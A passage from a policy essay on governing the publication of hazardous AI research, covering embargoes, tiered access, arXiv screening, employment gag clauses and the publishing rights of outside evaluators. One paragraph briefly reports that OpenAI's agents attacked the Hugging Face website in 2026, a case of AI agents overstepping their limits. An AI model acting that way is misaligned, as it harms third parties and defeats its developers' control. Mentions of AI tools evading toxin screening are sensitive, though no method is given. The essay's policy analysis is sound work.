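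That is useful evidence that restricted data can support further research and publications. It is not independent replication, because all twelve people who wrote the *Science* paper also wrote the second one, with one new colleague. A critic with no connection to the team would provide a better test.

Scientists can also check the general claim without handling anything dangerous. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out to reporters that the original team had not made any of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knew whether they would work. Making toxins to find out would have been dangerous and might have broken international treaties. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested harmless proteins instead and concluded that current AI tools can't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that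 it both keeps working and escapes screening. This result makes the original finding considerably less alarming, and anyone can discuss it openly. However, harmless proteins may not behave quite like toxins, and three of these researchers had also worked on the *Science* paper.

In coordinated disclosure, the developer also checks the finding. A company that confirms a flaw and changes its product to fix it has usually reproduced the problem first. Outsiders have to take the company's word for the details until the paper appears, but they wait only months.

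No such check exists if authors withhold the details permanently. WBHM describes an earlier team whose AI tool took under six hours to design 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria for nerve agents. The team published a warning but not the chemical structures, which was probably the right decision. But anyone who had only the paper had to trust the team's assessment of how dangerous the molecules were.

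The replies work best for researchers with a recognised affiliation. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could give a few wealthy groups and countries disproportionate control over AI advances. A committee that mostly approves people at famous institutions would worsen that problem, and it might turn away the critics who would try hardest to find a mistake. Publishing the number of applications and refusals would help outsiders judge whether this is happening.

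### Hazards that no patch can remove

| Design | Who sees the full work at first | What earns credit | When the rest comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with priority kept | Editors and a few colleagues | The date of receipt, then the full paper | When the danger has passed | One group refuses to join, or nobody ends the delay |
| Closed community | Colleagues with clearance | Internal papers, tests and promotion | After declassification, perhaps never | Outsiders rediscover the work and get the credit |
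| Coordinated disclosure | The authors and the developer | The full paper | After a repair or a deadline | Nobody can repair the flaw, or another group publishes first |
| Tiered access | The authors, a gatekeeper and approved users | A public paper on the main finding | When the gatekeeper judges it safe | A user leaks it, or an attacker rebuilds it |

Coordinated disclosure is the easiest of these methods for authors to accept, but it is the worst choice for a hazard that nobody can fix. If no remedy exists, a dangerous paper will be just as dangerous after a 90-day delay.

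Even a good patch may not last. Wittmann and colleagues (2026) warn that the repaired screening tools would stop working if AI learned to design toxins that barely resemble natural ones. Current AI design tools seem largely unable to do this. A gatekeeper can take such changes into account before releasing anything, which a fixed deadline doesn't allow.

Tiered access is therefore probably the best of the four for a lasting hazard, as long as the authors can separate the finding from the dangerous details. This was possible in the protein study because defenders needed to know that AI could get past the screening, but most didn't need the list of sequences. Attackers could still learn where to look from the public finding, so the authors had to judge that the warning was worth that risk.

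Some discoveries can't be summarized without revealing the sensitive part. Fermi and Anderson's result was essentially one number, and a summary saying that carbon was suitable for a reactor would have given away what mattered. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that one reason to suppress a finding would be if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. An embargo can work for such a result if the danger has a likely end, as the war did. If the danger has no likely end, the embargo needs a set date for review rather than automatic release.

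If a discovery stays dangerous indefinitely, only a closed community can credit the researchers, and this option brings them the least public recognition. Researchers are more likely to accept this arrangement if they have secure jobs and colleagues who can judge their work. A young researcher who keeps such a result quiet may lose a good part of her career, so somebody would have to pay her, as Szilard suggested in 1940.

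## Who can control publication, and which researchers each control reaches

Embargoes, coordinated disclosure and tiered access work only if somebody can get researchers to use them. Conferences and journals, preprint servers, employers, funders and governments all have some power to do so. They differ in what they can take away from a researcher and when they act. A funder can turn down a hazardous project before it starts, but a conference first sees the work when it is finished.

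### Conferences and journals

A conference's main sanction is rejecting a paper, which matters most to students and postdocs and hardly at all to independent developers who don't plan to submit one.

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) suggests how to use this influence. Like the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Partnership considers formal publication a good place to intervene. It makes two recommendations each to researchers, research leaders and venues.

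Researchers should explain in every paper, even when no venue requires it, how big an advance they claim, why they did the work, what harm could follow, and how much computing they used. Others can use the computing figure to estimate what a malicious group would have to spend to build something similar. Researchers should also discuss harm routinely, for example by holding seminars on their own projects.

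Research leaders should raise possible harms while a project is still an idea, because the team can easily change its plans at that stage. They should also praise staff who point out risks. Otherwise staff may keep quiet for fear of losing a grant or being scooped while a review delays their paper.

Conferences and journals should ask ordinary reviewers to assess how well authors have considered the consequences of their work, much as they assess how well authors know earlier work. A separate panel with experts from several fields should decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full. Before refusing a paper, the panel should look for a way to release it in part, such as removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people.

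Keeping the two tasks separate should make authors more honest. Authors at NeurIPS wrote bland impact statements because they feared rejection, and the Partnership on AI warns panels not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors admit. It also wants authors to discuss harm more when their paper makes a bigger advance, but acknowledges that they might understate their contribution to avoid the extra work. They probably wouldn't do this often, because a paper that claims little is also less likely to be accepted.

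The advice to researchers and leaders is voluntary, and the largest companies have gone against it by disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

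### Whether a preprint server could screen for danger

A preprint server can refuse a paper just before it becomes public, which conference review usually can't do. It can also suspend an author. On arXiv, the main server for AI, volunteer moderators with subject expertise check that a submission is original, substantive research in an acceptable form and that its authors have the right to distribute it, but they don't referee it. arXiv can refuse anything at its discretion, though its published examples of grounds for refusal don't mention misuse. Once it has announced a paper, arXiv treats it as part of the permanent record, so an author can't simply take it back later.

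arXiv has recently become stricter for a different reason, which is that AI tools have made papers easy to write. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that computer science authors must get a review article or position paper through peer review at a journal or conference before submitting it to the server. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, including low-effort ones that amounted to annotated bibliographies, and that it described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

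arXiv now requires these papers to be formally accepted before they are posted as preprints, which reverses the usual order. A conference that rejects a survey therefore also keeps it off arXiv, at least until another venue accepts it. The Montreal institute's argument depends on conferences having roughly this power over all research. Stanford authors still have an alternative, because the Stanford Digital Repository invites them to deposit the papers arXiv no longer takes and gives each one a permanent identifier for citations.

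The rule doesn't restrict papers on hazardous methods, so a paper explaining how to use a dangerous technique doesn't have to wait for peer review, even though a position paper warning about the technique does.

Screening submissions for danger would add to arXiv moderators' workload, which is already growing fast. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period, according to The Insider (2026). At September's volume, spending ten minutes checking each submission for danger would take about 6,700 hours a month, or 42 people working full time.

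Software could screen submissions first. If one submission in 1,000 is hazardous (about 40 a month), a program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 36 hazardous papers and about 806 harmless ones each month. Experts who spent an hour on each would need about 842 hours a month, or five full-time posts, which a server could probably afford. But the program would still miss four hazardous papers a month, and more than 95% of the papers it held up would be harmless. The experts would probably also miss some of the 36, since the two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three flagged papers.

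bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, already screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. It handles far fewer papers than arXiv, and biologists have official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins to check against. AI researchers have no such list.

A screening program would also need constant replacement. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools against AI-generated papers have a short useful life, because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures. Researchers with hazardous papers could likewise describe a method in blander terms, or post the work on a code-sharing site, where no moderator reads it first.

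### Contracts that cover more than papers

Employers can control publication at every stage because they choose projects, approve papers and can dismiss anyone who releases work without permission. Company publication rules mostly concern papers, but employment contracts also cover blog posts, interviews and talks. Some contract terms still apply after the job ends.

In autumn 2026, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain discovered that their contracts forbade them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that the non-disparagement clause came to light on 21 October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, described it to the BBC. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit, posted the wording from his 2024 agreement and complained that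 it made no exception for whistleblowing. Dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that existing contracts still contain the clause and that current staff want Google to remove it. A promise not to enforce the clause protects staff less than removing it would, since a later executive could change the policy.

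British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a contract void to the extent that it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is one that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, another breach of the law, a danger to health and safety, or a similar failure. The conditions are stricter for telling the public than for telling an employer or a regulator, and the opinion that a company is moving too fast may not qualify. One employee quoted by IBTimes UK doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would still intimidate people.

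OpenAI had a similar dispute in May 2024 over its exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Such a term gives an employer power over former staff, whom it can no longer dismiss.

Non-disparagement clauses protect an employer's reputation but are badly suited to controlling hazardous research. A former employee could describe a dangerous technique without criticising anybody, although a confidentiality clause might forbid it. They would risk a lawsuit if they wrote that the company's safety tests were poor, so the public loses some of the warnings it most needs.

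### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies can also restrict people they don't employ. Outside evaluators, who test a company's models and report on their risks, need the company's permission for access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside a company should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI agreed within days.

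Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have stopped a person embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, so evaluators would have faced limits on their careers as well as their reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

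Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may say whether OpenAI made major redactions.

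These positions still leave the companies considerable power. A new evaluator, who has the least bargaining strength, gets the least freedom under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's policy lets readers know that something is missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or evidence of danger. Sometimes it is both, as with the size of a model's training run, which could help a competitor and help an outsider judge the model's risks. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

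A company can influence a report without blocking its publication. After OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the nonprofits edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions other than the redacted information. They also said their decisions about drafting and redaction were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, much as academics who want good reviews do.

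### Funders

Funders can refuse a grant or attach conditions to it before the research begins. This gives them power over academics who need expensive equipment or paid assistants, but little over company scientists or developers who pay for their own computing.

Stanford University tested an early review of this kind. Before its Institute for Human-Centered AI released certain grants, applicants had to describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel then discussed the answers with them. In *Ethics and Society Review*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe the first year, when the panel considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These researchers were reporting on themselves to a university that had just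 funded them, but their responses were more favorable than the reactions to NeurIPS's impact statements, perhaps because researchers have less to lose by changing a project they haven't started.

More often, funders push towards openness. The Partnership on AI imagines a team whose grant requires it to publish everything, but which discovers serious risks halfway through the project. The team would have to break the agreement or release the hazardous part. A funder could avoid this by writing an exception into the grant, with an outside panel to approve its use.

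### Governments and the exemption for fundamental research

Governments can impose the heaviest penalties, including fines and prison, and these can affect even people who don't care about a career. But American export law does not restrict most academic AI research.

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, so explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. But the regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The policy goes back to a 1985 directive in which President Reagan said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the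 government should use classification when it needs secrecy.

The exemption gives universities a reason to publish. A laboratory that agrees with a sponsor to withhold hazardous results can lose the exemption, and might then need a licence before its foreign students could work on the project. It regains the exemption when the restriction ends, so a short embargo causes fewer problems than a permanent one. Many universities refuse contracts that limit publication.

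Publication can also take other material out of the regulations. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. Under that rule, a company might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but not to post it publicly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

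American courts are also wary of stopping publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information and made the order against the magazine pointless.

Other countries control publication differently. In 2011, a Dutch team led by Ron Fouchier altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended leaving out some details, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript. The Dutch government meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later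 set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

### An international ban on some AI research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want governments to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

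The agreement would prohibit research that undermines its limit on computing, as well as papers about that research. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer can stay within the limit and train a model that would once have taken eight times as much computing. A method for training large models on thousands of scattered home computers would undermine the limit even more, because inspectors could no longer find the chips.

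Much of the case for limits of this kind rests on the fact that nobody can take back a release. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that a laboratory can still publish later what it withholds now. They add that open publication helps careless developers as much as careful ones, and that the unilateralist's curse makes the careless ones the most likely to release a dangerous system. The leading laboratories might also feel less pressure to cut corners if fewer groups were close behind them.

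A warning published two years late may be useless, though. Wasil and colleagues accept that restrictions can keep information from outside researchers who would have found a flaw, and that concentrating power in a few companies is undesirable if those companies turn out to be irresponsible.

A ban on research also raises problems that a limit on computing does not. Inspectors can look for a large data centre, but a person can work out a better algorithm on paper. Catching that person might take interviews, informers and surveillance of private messages. The authorities would have to say in advance which ideas are dangerous, and nobody could have done that for backpropagation in 1986. If violators stopped publishing, rival governments would know less about the violators' work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the proposed agreement, and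 that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

### Five researchers under the same controls

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each gatekeeper can influence five kinds of researcher who want to release hazardous work. The government row assumes that American export rules apply to the first four.

| Gatekeeper | Doctoral student | Tenured academic | Company scientist | Independent developer | Researcher in another country |
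|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal | Strong: needs acceptances to get a job | Moderate: co-authors need them | Weak once hired | Very weak | Strong if local employers value the same venues |
| Preprint server | Moderate: gains readers and a dated claim | Weak: has other outlets | Weak: can use the company website | Weak: can post code elsewhere | Moderate: may have to supply a translation |
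| Employer | Moderate: depends on the supervisor | Weak: has a secure post | Very strong: controls pay, shares and approval | None | Depends on the job and local law |
| Funder | Strong, through the supervisor's grant | Strong for costly projects | Weak | Weak without a grant | Strong only for local funders |
| Government | Weak if the research is fundamental | Weak if the research is fundamental | Moderate: can restrict unpublished technology | Weak: hard to find beforehand | Depends on that country's law |

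Doctoral students face pressure from almost everyone who can control publication. Independent developers face very little, so tightening every existing control would still leave them largely free to publish. Company scientists answer mainly to their employer, so how well that control works depends on whether the employer cares about the hazard.

### Who pays for the restrictions

Rules that apply equally to everyone often burden students and outsiders most. arXiv's recent admission rules are an example, though they have nothing to do with hazard. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, an email address at a reputable institution was enough. A student can ask her supervisor for an endorsement, but someone working alone may have to persuade a stranger.

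In October arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors can submit ten papers a month, while a lone author can submit two. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit this way. Rejected papers also count, which is harder on newcomers who are still learning what moderators will accept. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap, and few people write more than two good papers a month, so the burden is small. A hazard review that also fell hardest on lone authors and newcomers would be more serious, because it could delay the one paper a student needs.

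Researchers who don't write in English face another expense, because arXiv now requires an English version of every submission. It does so partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. They would need to understand a paper at least as well to screen it for danger. Physics Today reports that the announcement of the requirement drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for the server.

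Small organisations may not have the staff for a thorough pre-publication review, and the Partnership on AI worries that they could be at a disadvantage if such reviews become standard. It also worries that talented young researchers might choose employers with no review because publishing everything is better for their careers. If that happened often, the most ambitious new researchers would end up at the laboratories that take the least care over what they publish.

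Blocking safety research harms the public. Refusing to publish a paper on a model's weakness doesn't fix the weakness, and outsiders can't tell how many such warnings have been withheld. Employers can also present commercial secrecy as caution. To help readers tell the difference, the Partnership on AI suggests that authors disclose any changes their company made to a paper, though it admits that enforcing this would need more thought. Another rough test is whether the company will show the withheld work to qualified people who don't compete with it. A company worried only about misuse should be able to share the work with a careful evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, so one that refuses everyone is probably protecting something else.

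Strict rules in one country may also shift work to another, or leave it to researchers already there. China leads the world in AI publications and citations, according to Stanford HAI, and its number of papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though the figure doesn't show why. American rules alone would therefore miss a large part of the field.

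In the earlier example, ten groups each had a 20% chance of releasing a hazardous result, which made the chance of at least one release 89%. If the groups are spread over several countries and a control reaches six of them, cutting their individual chances to 2%, the chance of at least one release falls only to 64%. Extending the control to all ten would lower it to 18%. A moderate rule that covers every group can therefore reduce the risk more than a severe rule that covers half of them.

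### Rules for designing a control

Controls should apply before the first public release, and preferably before the work begins. Funders and supervisors are best placed to apply them that early. Early controls miss dangers that appear only in the results, as often happens in basic research, and projects that need no outside money. A second check before the preprint would catch some of the unexpected results.

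Researchers who agree to delay publication should receive credit that employers recognise. The Partnership on AI suggests that a venue could accept a paper but delay publishing it, while the authors add it to a log of delayed publications to show employers. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories store findings in private repositories with a time stamp. Neither approach helps researchers if hiring committees ignore entries they can't read, and both lose much of their value if another group publishes the result first.

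People who would profit from secrecy should not decide alone whether a paper is hazardous. Wasil and colleagues propose review boards made up of a laboratory's safety and security staff, which would at least keep product managers out of the decision. The board should give its reasons in writing and set a date to reconsider them, so that the company can't cite safety to delay a paper indefinitely for commercial reasons. But the board's members would still work for the company, and the arrangement fails if they fear for their jobs. It also fails if outside members depend on the company for access.

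Contracts should separate confidential details from criticism. An employer can reasonably bar a former employee from publishing model weights or an unpatched security flaw, but that doesn't require a lifetime ban on unfavourable opinions. Evaluators should be free to publish their conclusions and to say what kind of information a company removed. Some conclusions can't be stated without the dangerous detail, and tiered access may then be the only way to let anyone check them.

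Any screening should be narrow enough for experts to do quickly. A preprint server could start by checking for a short list of specific dangers, such as working attack code for unpatched software, and post everything else immediately. This approach would spare most students a delay, but it would miss hazards nobody had thought to list, and the list would need revising as attackers' abilities changed.

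Gatekeepers should coordinate their rules, because each one misses people whom another can reach. A conference shouldn't reject a paper for withholding data that a safety panel told its authors to withhold, and a funder shouldn't demand the release of code that a journal has placed under tiered access. Coordination will not stop a capable person who needs no job, grant or accepted paper and can do the work on an ordinary computer. Defenders would do better to prepare for the release of hazards that such a person could produce.
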